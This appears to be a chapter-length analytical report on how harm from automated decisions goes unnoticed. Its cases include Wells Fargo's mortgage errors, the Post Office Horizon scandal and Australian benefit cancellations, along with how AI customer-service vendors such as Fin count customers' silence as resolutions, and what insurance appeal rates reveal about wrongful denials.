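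A coupon without an apology raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, after subtracting the value of the coupon. Apologies without a coupon had little effect, and by the end of the 84 days it was slightly negative. These differences are hard to detect even in an experiment of this size. The 186,584 riders who received nothing spent an average of $45.42 in the following week, and the 191,825 who received a basic apology spent $45.86. That 1% gap was statistically significant in the raw averages but not after the researchers adjusted for riders' past behaviour and other factors.

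The trial also suggests that compensation works better when a company knows whom it has harmed. A $5 coupon sent after a late trip raised spending significantly more than one sent at a random time. The comparison is imperfect because the two offers had different terms. Riders could use the random coupon repeatedly, but only for a week. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the retention team's general fee cut would make up for the wrong refusals.

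### Bank customers after fraud

Research on fraud victims comes closer to the card issuer's problem. Somanchi and Telang analysed data from 2008 to 2013 on about 500,000 customers of a large American bank. In *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty*, an early version of their research from 2016, they counted how many customers closed all their accounts within six months of reporting a suspicious charge. They matched each customer who had a confirmed unauthorised charge with three who had reported no fraud but had similar balances, activity and time with the bank.

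| What happened | Customers | Left within six months |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud reported (matched group) | 59,764 | 3.8% |
| Unauthorised charge, refunded by the bank | 20,104 | 6.7% |
| Charge refunded by the merchant | 3,034 | 5.7% |
| Customer withdrew the complaint | 1,210 | 5.5% |
| Bank judged the charge valid and refused a refund | 1,962 | 13.1% |

These figures also show dilution. The gap between 6.7% and 3.8% amounts to about 570 extra departures over nearly five years, or roughly one in every 900 customers in the data.

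Customers the bank refused to refund are the closest equivalent to wrongly declined cardholders, and they left at the highest rate. But the bank may have been right to refuse many of these claims, and someone who makes a false claim may already be planning to leave. The researchers had not yet matched this group with similar customers. After adjusting for age, balance and a few other characteristics, they found that a refused claim was associated with a 7.3-percentage-point higher chance of leaving, and an unauthorised charge with a 3.2-point higher chance.

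Customers who report fraud may differ from other customers in ways the bank does not record, so the researchers then compared people who left soon after an event with people who had the same kind of event but stayed longer. The estimates fell to 2.7 points for refused claims and 1 point for unauthorised charges, about a third of their earlier size, though both remained statistically significant. An issuer's estimate of the effect of its own refusals would probably depend just as heavily on which customers it compares.

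*Mitigating Churn After Online Financial Fraud* (Somanchi, Kanuri and Telang, 2025) examines whether fraud victims leave their bank when it identifies who was responsible. Compared with customers who had experienced no fraud, victims who never learned who was responsible were 41% more likely to leave (95% confidence interval 24% to 57%), while victims whose bank named a culprit were 62% less likely to leave (31% to 94%). If 10% of customers normally leave, these relative changes correspond to about 14% and 4% of victims leaving.

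Kanuri writes in *Customers can become more loyal if their banks solve fraud cases* that the data covered 22,953 fraud victims, all of whom got their money back, and that the bank found the culprit in about 13% of cases. An analyst who pooled all the victims would therefore find that departures rose by about 27%. This average would hide two opposite effects, since the few customers who became more loyal would partly offset the many who became less loyal.

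The surprising increase in loyalty is the less certain of the two results, because the bank did not choose at random which crimes to solve, so the solved cases may have differed from the rest. The earlier paper, which appears to use much the same data, treated merchants' errors and charges by relatives as cases with a known culprit. It found that customers whose merchant refunded them were still somewhat more likely to leave than those without fraud, although its second comparison showed no significant effect. According to WTOP's *Should Banks Hunt Down Fraudsters?* (2025), an experiment with consumers in the 2025 paper found that trust in the bank's ability to protect their money mattered most.

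It isn't clear what these results imply for a wrongly declined customer. No thief has taken her money, and nobody has to investigate who was responsible, because her own bank was. She might be angrier than a fraud victim, or she might be glad that the bank is careful. According to WTOP, Kanuri observed that fraud victims were much more likely to leave when the bank held them responsible for the charge, which suggests that feeling accused matters.

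Reactions can also fade. In *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) studied customers in India after a breach at a food delivery platform exposed their names, email addresses and passwords. Digital payments fell by about 9% relative to cash, but only briefly. An issuer that looked only at the first weeks after a refusal could therefore overestimate the lasting harm, or miss customers who leave a year later.

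### Surveys of declined cardholders

The most widely quoted figures on false declines come from the research firm Javelin. Marchini and Van Dyke (2015), in *Overcoming False Positives*, surveyed 3,200 American consumers online in November 2014. About 15% of cardholders said they had had at least one false decline in the past year. Of those, 26% said they had bought less from the merchant afterwards and 32% that they had stopped shopping there. Riskified sponsored the paper, though Javelin says it produced the work independently. In a related release, Javelin reports that 39% of declined cardholders had abandoned the card.

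These are people's own accounts of what they did, sometimes months earlier, and nobody checked them against purchase records. Some respondents may also have been wrong about why their payment failed. The survey has no comparison group, although people stop using shops and cards for many reasons. The 32% is based on at most about 480 people (15% of 3,200), so its margin of error is at least 4 percentage points, larger than the 1.65 points Javelin gives for the whole survey.

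Other industry figures have similar problems.

| Source | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Customers with more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again | People with many declines may differ from others in other ways |
| FICO, citing Datos Insights | A third of financial institutions have lost 2–5% of their cardholders because of declined payments | Institutions can seldom know why customers left |
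| ATM Marketplace | Over 42% of consumers say a false decline would motivate them to leave their bank | Measures what people expect to do |

Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) promotes the company's own fraud technology, and FICO's *Overlimit Authorizations* promotes a way to approve more payments. The FICO page discusses payments declined for insufficient funds, not suspected fraud. A 2–5% loss of customers would also be 20 to 50 times the invented issuer's 0.1%. The invented figure may be too low, but the institutions could only have reached theirs by solving the attribution problem or guessing.

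The 42% reported by ATM Marketplace probably overstates how many people would leave. In the American bank's records, only 13.1% of customers closed all their accounts within six months of a refused claim, and a refused claim usually costs the customer more than a declined payment. People often intend to switch banks but don't. Abandoning one card takes no effort, though, so Javelin's 39% for card use could be more accurate than the 42% for closed accounts.

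These surveys are reasonable evidence that false declines annoy many people and that some of them spend less afterwards, but they are a poor guide to how many customers an issuer loses. A better study would follow cardholders whose legitimate payments were declined, along with similar customers who had no declines, for at least a year. It would count lost spending as well as closed accounts, and it would not be funded by companies that sell fraud software. Issuers have most of the necessary records, but no independent study of this kind appears to be public, so the 15% departure rate in the invented example remains an assumption.

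## Cases in which the harm stayed hidden for years

The figures for the invented issuer rest on assumptions. In a few real cases, however, somebody reviewed old decisions and counted the people affected. The counts came late and some changed considerably, but they give a rough idea of how long an error can last in ordinary use.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

When an American homeowner falls behind on a mortgage, the bank may modify the loan's terms to make it easier to repay. Otherwise it can foreclose, which means taking the home and selling it. Wells Fargo used software to check whether borrowers qualified for a modification. According to *Exhibit 13* of the bank's 2018 annual report, the software overstated the attorneys' fees for foreclosure. Because the test included those fees, some borrowers who should have qualified did not.

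The tests came from several housing programmes, including those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies. In a much simplified example, a borrower qualifies if her debt, including fees, is at most $200,000. She owes $198,000 before fees and the true fees are $1,500, so she passes with a total of $199,500. If the tool enters $3,000 in fees instead, her total is $201,000 and she fails.

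The bank never charged borrowers the inflated fees, so no bill showed a wrong amount for them to dispute. Borrowers who were refused help knew only that the bank had told them they did not qualify.

If a borrower lost her home after the bank refused to help her, her own finances seemed to explain it. She had already missed payments, and the bank had checked whether it could help. The foreclosure appeared to confirm that she could not afford the loan. But the refusal had removed one of her ways to avoid foreclosure, so the outcome was poor evidence that the refusal was right. This resembles a self-fulfilling prediction, although the bank's tool made an arithmetic error and did not forecast anything.

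The bank published two counts in 2018, an initial one reported in August (Fortune, 2018) and a revised one reported in November (Fortune, 2018).

| | August 2018 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the errors | April 2010 to October 2015 | March 2010 to April 2018 |
| Customers wrongly refused or not offered help | About 625 | 870 |
| Foreclosures among them | About 400 | About 545 |

According to National Mortgage News, Wells Fargo discovered the error in an internal review. The bank dated the correction to 20 October 2015 in its first disclosure and to 2 October in its annual report. Either way, almost three years passed between the correction and the announcement.

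The first correction also left related errors in place. In an expanded review, the bank found that the tool had used wrong maximum fees for some accounts until new controls were introduced in April 2018. DS News reported that this added 245 customers to the count, an increase of 39%. The first count had covered the harm from one known error, and the bank found the rest only by looking for similar errors. The bank said in its annual report that it did not expect the numbers to change materially again.

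Even the larger count averages little more than 100 wrong refusals a year, at a bank that claimed to serve one in three American households. They would have been too few to notice in any company-wide total of refusals or foreclosures.

### Did the error cause the foreclosures?

IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals "Calculation Error" That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports that the bank saw no clear "cause and effect" relationship between the error and the foreclosures. This is hard to disprove for any one borrower, because even with a loan modification she might have missed the new payments and lost her home a year later.

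The argument is much weaker for the whole group. Banks modify loans because this lets some borrowers keep homes they would otherwise lose. If, for example, 40% of the 545 would have lost their homes even with a modification, then the error caused the other 327 foreclosures, although nobody could identify those families. Fortune overstated the harm when it described "545 mistaken home foreclosures", because it assumed that every modification would have worked.

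A better estimate would come from comparing the refused borrowers with similar ones who barely qualified for a modification and received it. Of the 870 refused borrowers, 545 (63%) lost their homes. If the rate in the comparison group were 30%, a figure invented here for illustration, the difference would suggest about 284 additional foreclosures. A bank would have the records to calculate the real rate.

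Foreclosures are also only part of the harm, since some of the other 325 customers may have borrowed from relatives or sold their homes in a hurry. The bank initially set aside $8 million for compensation, about $12,800 for each of the first 625 customers. It later reported that it had contacted substantially all of the customers it had identified and offered them free mediation.

### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

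Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, was the accounting system in British post office branches. Based on its accounts, people at the Post Office decided to demand money from subpostmasters, who ran the branches, and to suspend and prosecute them. Because people made these decisions, Horizon is not an automated decision system in the sense used here, but the case shows what can happen when people treat a computer's output as a fact about a person.

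Suppose Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, shows that a branch should have £7,000 in cash, but the subpostmaster counts £5,000. She may have taken £2,000, or the software may have recorded £2,000 that never existed. The shortfall is the same either way, so you can't tell the cause from its size. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, many of whom were convicted of theft.

The inquiry into the scandal, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known it was faulty. They still maintained that its data were accurate. The supplier therefore had some of the evidence needed to uncover the harm while the prosecutions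 continued.

City AM reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted in the Post Office Horizon scandal and that only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted, so roughly 19 out of 20 prosecutions ended in a conviction. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* instead gives about 1,000 as the number of people wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

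A conviction helps show that the Post Office prosecuted the right person only if the court had evidence independent of the original accusation. If the court relied on the same faulty accounts as the accusation, its verdict repeated the error and made it look better established. A manager might still have taken the Post Office's conviction rate as proof that it was prosecuting the right people.

Subpostmasters did much to expose the problem. In 2017, more than 500 of them brought a group case, 18 years after the first of these prosecutions. The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. The public inquiry began in 2022, but the scandal became widely known only in January 2024, when a television drama about it drew more than ten million viewers.

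### Counting Horizon's victims

Far more people were harmed than were prosecuted. By the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion through the compensation schemes, an average of about £132,000 each. Thousands had lost their contracts or been suspended, and many had covered the supposed shortfalls with their own money.

Those repayments helped hide the error. When a subpostmaster paid £2,000 to cover a shortfall that did not exist, her branch's accounts balanced again and the Post Office appeared to have recovered a loss. The invented issuer's "fraud prevented" total had the same flaw because it counted a mistake as money saved.

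Money is also a poor measure of the worst harm. The Independent reports that the inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

The number of victims may rise further. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, the benefits ministry, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud with the Post Office's support. It would be wrong to count them all as victims before their cases are reviewed, but the reviews have been slow.

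Responsibility is less settled than the human cost. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) says the first volume covers compensation and the scandal's effects on people. According to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, Williams left his conclusions on who was at fault for later. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the report and called even that unlikely.

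Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police have gathered eight million documents and hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, almost three decades after the first prosecutions. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has accepted that the software was not the only cause of the harm. "Lots of people made choices over two decades", he said in a Post Office statement (2025).

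### Automated benefit cancellations in Australia

Australians who receive unemployment benefits usually have to look for work and attend appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, is a set of rules and software that records missed obligations and applies penalties, up to cancelling a person's payments.

In April 2022 a change in the law gave officials discretion over certain payment cancellations, so they had to consider a person's circumstances first. The software continued to cancel payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, reported in August 2025 that 964 people had their payments cancelled this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

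Anyone who looked at one of these cases would have found an ordinary explanation, because the record showed that the person had failed to meet an obligation, and cancellation was the expected result. No official had exercised judgment, but a log of completed cancellations would not show that this step was missing.

A drift alarm would not have helped either, because the law had changed but the inputs may have stayed the same. Somebody had to compare the program with the new legislation to notice the error.

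The 964 people had their benefits cancelled without a required step. Some might have lost their payments even if an official had considered every case properly, just as some of Wells Fargo's borrowers might have lost their homes anyway. But the person who lost her income had no way to know whether she was one of them, and the government could find out only by deciding the cases again.

### England's missing breast-screening invitations

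People can also blame software for more harm than it caused. In May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women in England had not received an invitation to their final breast screening. He blamed a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 and said, based on statistical modelling, that it might have shortened between 135 and 270 lives.

For years, nobody noticed a failure. A woman who receives no invitation has nothing to query, and she may assume she has passed the age limit. If she later develops cancer, neither she nor her doctor has an obvious reason to connect it with a missing invitation. The case therefore appeared to be a clear example of invisible harm.

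The original explanation was a fault in the program that applied the rules, but an independent review later in 2018 attributed much of the problem to confusion and disagreement over the age at which invitations should stop. The first estimate also proved far too high.

The number of missed invitations depends on how the upper age limit is interpreted. England invites women for breast screening about every three years, and the programme was usually described as covering ages 50 to 70. That can mean up to a woman's 70th birthday or up to the day before her 71st. If her next invitation fell due when she was 70 and a half and was never sent, it counts as missed only under the second interpretation. Software that followed one rule perfectly could therefore appear to fail when judged by the other.

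The estimate of shortened lives was even less certain. It was the number of supposedly missed invitations multiplied by the estimated benefit of one more screening, so any error in the number of invitations carried through to it. At three deaths for every 10,000 missed screenings, 450,000 missed screenings would give 135 deaths, while 100,000 would give 30.

Publishing an early estimate was still defensible, because women who might have missed a screening needed to know quickly, and waiting for a complete review could have delayed a diagnosis. But officials should have kept the estimate of harm separate from the explanation of its cause. They had not settled what counted as an error, so their first estimate was too high. Wells Fargo's first count turned out too low because the bank had not found all the errors.

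### How long discovery takes

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied campaigns against 40 algorithms, 24 of which an organisation had abandoned in at least one place. They built a timeline for each case from news articles, court documents and other public records, and published detailed timelines for three.

| System | First used | What people discovered, and when | Delay | What happened next |
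|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takaful, which allocates cash assistance in Jordan | May 2019 | Harm: Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021 | 29 months | Still in use when the study appeared |
| Predictive policing pilot in Pittsburgh | February 2017 | Its existence: researchers published an evaluation in October 2018 | 20 months | The city said in June 2020 that it had ended |
| Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders | February 2022 | Possible harm: a news report in May 2023 drew attention to it | 15 months | Its operator announced its closure a week later |

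The delays measure different things. In October 2018, Pittsburgh's residents learned that the system existed, but not necessarily that it had harmed anyone. In Jordan, people who had lost assistance presumably knew about their own losses before Human Rights Watch arrived. The researchers chose these timelines partly to show how much cases vary, so the average of about 21 months is not a reliable estimate of the typical delay.

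Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms in consumer products were abandoned more quickly than those that organisations used to make decisions about people. Someone who receives bad advice from a chatbot can post a screenshot of it, but a tenant or benefit claimant may not know that software played any part in their case, and can't enter different answers to see whether the result changes.

Outsiders sometimes overcome this by collecting cases. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. They could do this before the harm occurred because the state had published its plan. The refused mortgage applicants had no such opportunity, since each saw only her own refusal.

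Even people who notice a harm immediately may need years to stop it. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm that cut many disabled people's hours of home care, they knew at once that they had lost help. Nobody in the state administration could explain one recipient's cut, and the state abandoned the system only three years later, after a court ruled against it. The settlement paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs but nothing to hundreds of others with similar losses.

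When a bank wrongly refuses applicants, the refusals are spread over years and among strangers, so nobody outside the bank can easily see a pattern. The harm was easier to see in 2020, when British examination boards used an algorithm to assign school grades. Students received their results at the same time and could compare them with their teachers' assessments and with each other's results. After protests, the boards withdrew the grades within about a week and revised them.

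### Why many cases never produce a count

Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an organisation abandoned an algorithm after using it, the organisation did not reconsider its past decisions. To their knowledge, no employer went back to the applications its software had rejected, and no agency reopened the child welfare cases it had closed, so switching off the systems did not reveal who had already been harmed.

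Wells Fargo's errors lasted for years and its first count was too low, but the bank is unusual because it checked old refusals, published numbers and revised them. Another company could fix the same error, keep no tally and appear to have a better record. A large published count may therefore partly reflect a more thorough investigation.

A bank could also have found such an error earlier by recalculating a random sample of refusals, one of the audit methods discussed later. It could have checked the fees against the limits set by the housing programmes. The other cases also involved an external rule or fact to check against, such as the cash in a till, the text of a law or a woman's age. But nobody can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. Errors that cannot be checked this way are probably harder to discover and therefore less likely to appear in a collection of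 known cases.

Johnson and colleagues looked for cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct, and they acknowledge that their English-language search probably missed others. Of the 40 systems they studied, 24 were abandoned, but this is not a general rate of abandonment because the study included only systems that someone had criticised.

Discovery times have a similar bias. Suppose ten systems develop harmful errors in the same year. People discover three of the errors after one year and three after five, while the other four are still hidden after ten. A researcher who knows only about the six discovered cases will calculate an average delay of three years. Counting each hidden error as a ten-year delay would raise the average to 5.8 years, and even that would be too low because those errors are still undiscovered.

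Well-known cases may also be biased in the other direction, overstating how long a typical error lasts, because an organisation that finds an error within a week and quietly corrects it is unlikely to attract a journalist or a public inquiry. Nobody can tell from published cases which bias is larger, or how many organisations have an error like Wells Fargo's and have not looked for it.

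## Customer service, complaints and appeals where silence counts as success

When a customer asks for help, gets an answer and never writes again, the answer may have solved her problem or she may have given up. The record is the same either way, and many support departments count it as a success.

Suppose the invented card issuer has an AI agent answer 1,000 customers. It solves the problem for 600 of them, of whom 150 reply with thanks and 450 just leave. Of the 400 it fails to help, 200 ask for a person and 200 leave. The issuer treats everyone who did not ask for more help as a solved case, so it reports a resolution rate of 80% when the agent really helped 60%. If h is the share of customers the agent helps, and s is the share of the others who leave without a word, then:

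reported resolution rate = h + (1 − h) × s

Here the rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A better agent that helped 80% of customers would raise it to 90%. But the issuer could also reach 90% with the existing agent by hiding the button for contacting a person, if 75% of the unhelped customers then left quietly instead of 50%. A manager who sees only the rate can't tell which change happened.

The issuer has direct evidence only from the customers who replied. If all the thanks were sincere, and nobody who asked for a person had already been helped, the true share of customers who were helped is between 15% and 80%.

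### How Fin counts a resolution

Fin is an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. Its maker, Intercom, renamed itself Fin in May 2026 and kept the Intercom name for its help-desk software (Intercom, 2026). According to Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), more than 7,000 teams use the agent, and its average resolution rate is 67%.

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines the two kinds of resolution the company recognises. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. According to Fin's pricing page, 24 hours of silence is enough for an assumed resolution. The business using Fin normally pays $0.99 for either kind.

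| What the customer does | How the company records it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks Fin for its answer | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Leaves satisfied without replying | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Leaves frustrated without replying | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Asks for a person after an answer | Escalation | Usually none |
| Ignores a clarifying question from Fin | Abandoned conversation | None |
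| Returns later to the same conversation for more help | Resolution deducted | None |

A customer's silence therefore counts as success if it follows an answer from Fin, and as abandonment if it follows a question from Fin. It is reasonable not to count customers who received no answer as successes, since an answer can't have helped them, but the rule still counts customers who go silent after a useless answer.

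The "usually" in the table allows for an exception. Some businesses set Fin to collect more information before it passes a customer to a person. Sher explains that if a customer asks for a person, is asked for this information and stops replying, the conversation still counts as resolved and the business pays for it. This happens even though the customer has explicitly said that she needs more help.

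The company argues that charging per resolution aligns its interests with its clients', since it earns nothing when Fin fails. This is an advantage over charging per message, which would reward long and useless conversations. It works less well when failure is silent, because the company can then be paid for failures counted as resolutions. In the issuer's example, 200 of the 800 resolutions are false, and at $0.99 each they would bring the company $198.

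Other vendors use similar rules. SparrowDesk also waits 24 hours and then bills for an assumed resolution. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes an additional step in which a language model checks conversations the system has marked as resolved. This check could catch a customer who writes "that's not what I asked" and leaves, but a transcript can't show whether an apparently good answer worked after the customer closed the window.

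The resolution rate also depends on which conversations the company leaves out. In the summer of 2026 it stopped counting those where Fin was active but had no chance to answer, for example because the business had set it not to answer questions on certain topics. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a business that had 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The old method gives a resolution rate of 33% (250 / 750), and the new one gives 50% (250 / 500).

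The new rate is a fair measure of how well Fin does when it has a chance to answer, and the company announced the change openly. The change left the automation rate, which divides resolutions by all conversations, at 25%. But a chart that joined the old and new resolution rates would show a large improvement in a month when Fin helped no more customers than before.

### What businesses say about false resolutions

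bosbeest (2025) complained about a different kind of false resolution in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a January post on the company's user forum. The user's firm makes photo equipment for places such as museums and theme parks, where a breakdown quickly produces a queue of annoyed visitors. When Fin gave a wrong answer, the firm's staff stepped in before the customer had asked for a person. The firm was still billed for a resolution credited to Fin.

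According to bosbeest, the company had designed the rule to stop businesses from avoiding the fee by stepping in after every correct answer. That worry is legitimate, but the rule also gives a business a reason to let a customer struggle with bad advice until she asks for a person. Another user in the thread had told staff to wait for that request, though not explicitly to save money, and admitted that it was hard to watch.

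The company's employees first recommended better documentation and settings, and later suggested switching Fin off during outages. One of them eventually agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment. At an event on 21 May 2025, the company announced that a human reply would prevent the charge, but soon retracted this, saying it had described the billing incorrectly.

In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reported checking four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40 and supposedly resolved 16, but bosbeest judged that it had not solved nine of those. By that count, Fin resolved seven, or 17.5% rather than 40% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). The sample is tiny, and staff had helped the customer in some of the nine false resolutions.

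*Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (Wright, 2026) describes a problem closer to silent failure. Wright saw far more assumed than confirmed resolutions and found that many of the assumed ones were unresolved, usually when the question was complex or personal. An attempt to have Fin pass inactive customers to staff led it to pass on everybody, including people with basic questions.

Another user had the opposite experience. In August 2026, evidueMaker (2026) asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* whether other businesses had checked Fin's resolutions against their email and phone records. Someone whose team has about 2,000 conversations a month replied that they had audited Fin's resolutions several times and typically found only "a handful" that were false. In most of those cases, this user wrote, Fin had given a good answer and the customer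 had not followed it or had not liked it.

This is an anecdote, and the user did not say how many conversations the audits covered or how they established that a silent customer had been helped. Some of the false resolutions came to light because the customer returned through another channel, which a customer who gave up would not do. Blaming customers for not following instructions is also a judgment call, since the instructions may have been hard to follow. Still, the reply helps balance the complaints, because people with a grievance are more likely to start a thread than people whose software works. Fin may do much better at some businesses than at others.

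### Follow-up emails and customers who come back

The company corrects some false resolutions itself by deducting the resolution when a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. As evidueMaker pointed out, this misses customers who email, phone or open a new chat instead. One forum user recalled hearing from the company that a new ticket within 24 hours would also cancel the charge, but the published rules mention only the same conversation. A business can find some of these customers by linking its records across channels.

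In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) asked the company in May to report how many customers open a new conversation within a chosen period. In June, an employee marked the request as released but didn't describe what had changed. A low recontact rate is better evidence of resolution than silence in a single thread, but it has the same weakness, because customers who have given up don't open new conversations either.

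In June 2026 Intercom also introduced follow-up emails to customers who stop replying. *Follow-Up for Email* (2026) describes their purpose as "confirming the outcome rather than assuming it". The default delay is 24 hours, but businesses can set it from one hour to 30 days or turn the emails off.

These emails should help some people, but they won't necessarily reveal how many resolutions are false. Suppose the invented issuer emails all 650 customers who left silently. Of the 200 with an unsolved problem, 30% reply, and of the 450 who were helped, 10% reply, giving 60 and 45 replies. The issuer can now help 60 people it would have missed, though the other 140 with unsolved problems remain silent. But 57% of the replies come from customers with an unsolved problem, compared with 31% of the whole group. If the customers who were helped were more likely to reply, the replies would understate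 the share of unsolved problems instead.

Timing also matters, especially when an agent does more than answer questions. A contributor to evidueMaker's thread described a customer who leaves happy because Fin has told her that her refund is on its way, although it never went through. She might sincerely confirm the resolution the next day and discover the problem only when she reads her bank statement. The business could check its payment records without asking her.

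### Klarna's assistant and Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. These were two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that they resolved their requests in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

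The fall in repeat inquiries is the most informative of these figures, because a customer whose problem persists has a reason to ask again. But repeat inquiries would also fall if more customers gave up. Conversations can also be short because customers give up, and satisfaction scores normally come only from people who answer the survey.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company began to recruit human agents again but kept its AI assistant. His admission suggests that the early figures had missed something, though he did not say how many customers had received poor help.

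*Where a no gets decided (Customer service)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in 2025 in favour of an AI voice system. Within weeks, the bank reversed the decision, apologised and admitted that the roles were not redundant. It had claimed the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while the Finance Sector Union, which represents its staff, said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime to cope.

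The bank could discover this mistake quickly because its own employees had to take the calls the bot didn't resolve, and they had a union to speak for them. If the same callers had hung up on the bot and not tried again, calls would have fallen and the cuts might have looked justified. Neither the dispute nor the apology showed how many callers failed to get help.

Surveys can reach customers who left without complaining. Small (2026), in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots*, reports that the research company Qualtrics found nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI use in general. The figure does not show how many of them a human agent would have helped, and it can't be compared directly with a vendor's resolution rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly every quiet customer is satisfied.

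### How few people appeal a denied claim

Complaints and appeals are often an organisation's only news of its wrong refusals. The number it receives depends on several things besides the number of errors:

complaints on record = wrong decisions × share noticed × share of those reported × share of reports recorded

Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 wrong decisions. People notice 600 of them and report 60. Staff record 80% of those reports, so the dashboard shows 48 complaints. If a longer complaint form then halves the number of reports, the dashboard shows 24, and managers might conclude that the service has improved.

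American health insurance provides unusually good figures on how seldom people object. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that insurers denied about 85 million claims in 2024 from doctors and hospitals in their own networks, or 19% of such claims. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about one in 320.

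Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, so about a third of the appeals succeeded. (KFF's raw counts imply 63%, perhaps because the government withholds very small numbers.) Patients who lose an appeal can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer, but they did so for only about 4% of the upheld denials.

The 85 million unappealed denials may not all have harmed patients. A quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A doctor's office may also submit a new claim and get paid, but the original still counts as denied. The figures also don't show how many of the denials involved software.

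KFF's survey of patients is therefore a better guide to how people respond to problems they notice. In 2023, only one in ten insured adults who had experienced an insurance problem in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Some of the others may have resolved it with a phone call. But many people don't know their options. Only 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

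### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

Even if a third of appealed denials were wrong, the share among all denials could be different, because people choose whether to appeal and their reasons may be related to whether the denial was wrong. Applying the one-third rate to all denials would give about 29 million wrongly denied claims, but that estimate assumes patients appeal at random.

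Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims. Patients appeal 310 of them and win 105 of those appeals, close to the rates KFF found. For simplicity, assume every appeal is decided correctly. All three rows below fit these results.

| Wrong denials | Wrong denials appealed | Correct denials appealed | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 105 (5.3%) | 205 (0.2%) | 34% |
| 34,000 | 105 (0.3%) | 205 (0.3%) | 34% |
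| 60,000 | 105 (0.2%) | 205 (0.5%) | 34% |

In the first row, patients can usually tell when a denial is wrong and rarely contest a correct one. This could happen when the bill is large or a doctor offers to write a letter. In the third row, wrongly denied patients are less likely to appeal than correctly denied ones, perhaps because they are too ill or because the errors mostly involve small bills.

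The appeals are consistent with the third row, far-fetched as it may seem. Without further assumptions, the insurer knows only that at least 105 of its denials were wrong and at least 205 were correct, so its error rate could be anything from about 0.1% to 99.8%. This is the problem of selective labels again, except that patients decide which cases get a label. Even if 90% of appeals had succeeded, the range would be nearly as wide, because there would still be only 310 labeled cases.

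The outcomes of real appeals are also imperfect labels for whether the original decision was right. A patient may win because her doctor sends a test result the insurer had never seen, so the original denial may have followed the rules. A patient may also lose an internal appeal even though she was right, because the insurer is reviewing its own decision.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. In an early KFF release on the 2023 figures, insurers upheld 56% of appealed denials, compared with 66% a year later. The rise could reflect more careful denials, more weak appeals or a stricter review. The data may also be part of the explanation, since Lo, Long and colleagues (2025) later had to update their analysis, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, after the government corrected its figures.

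A steady number of appeals is weak evidence that denials are sound. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials in batches, and even mass denials like these can look uncontroversial when few patients appeal.

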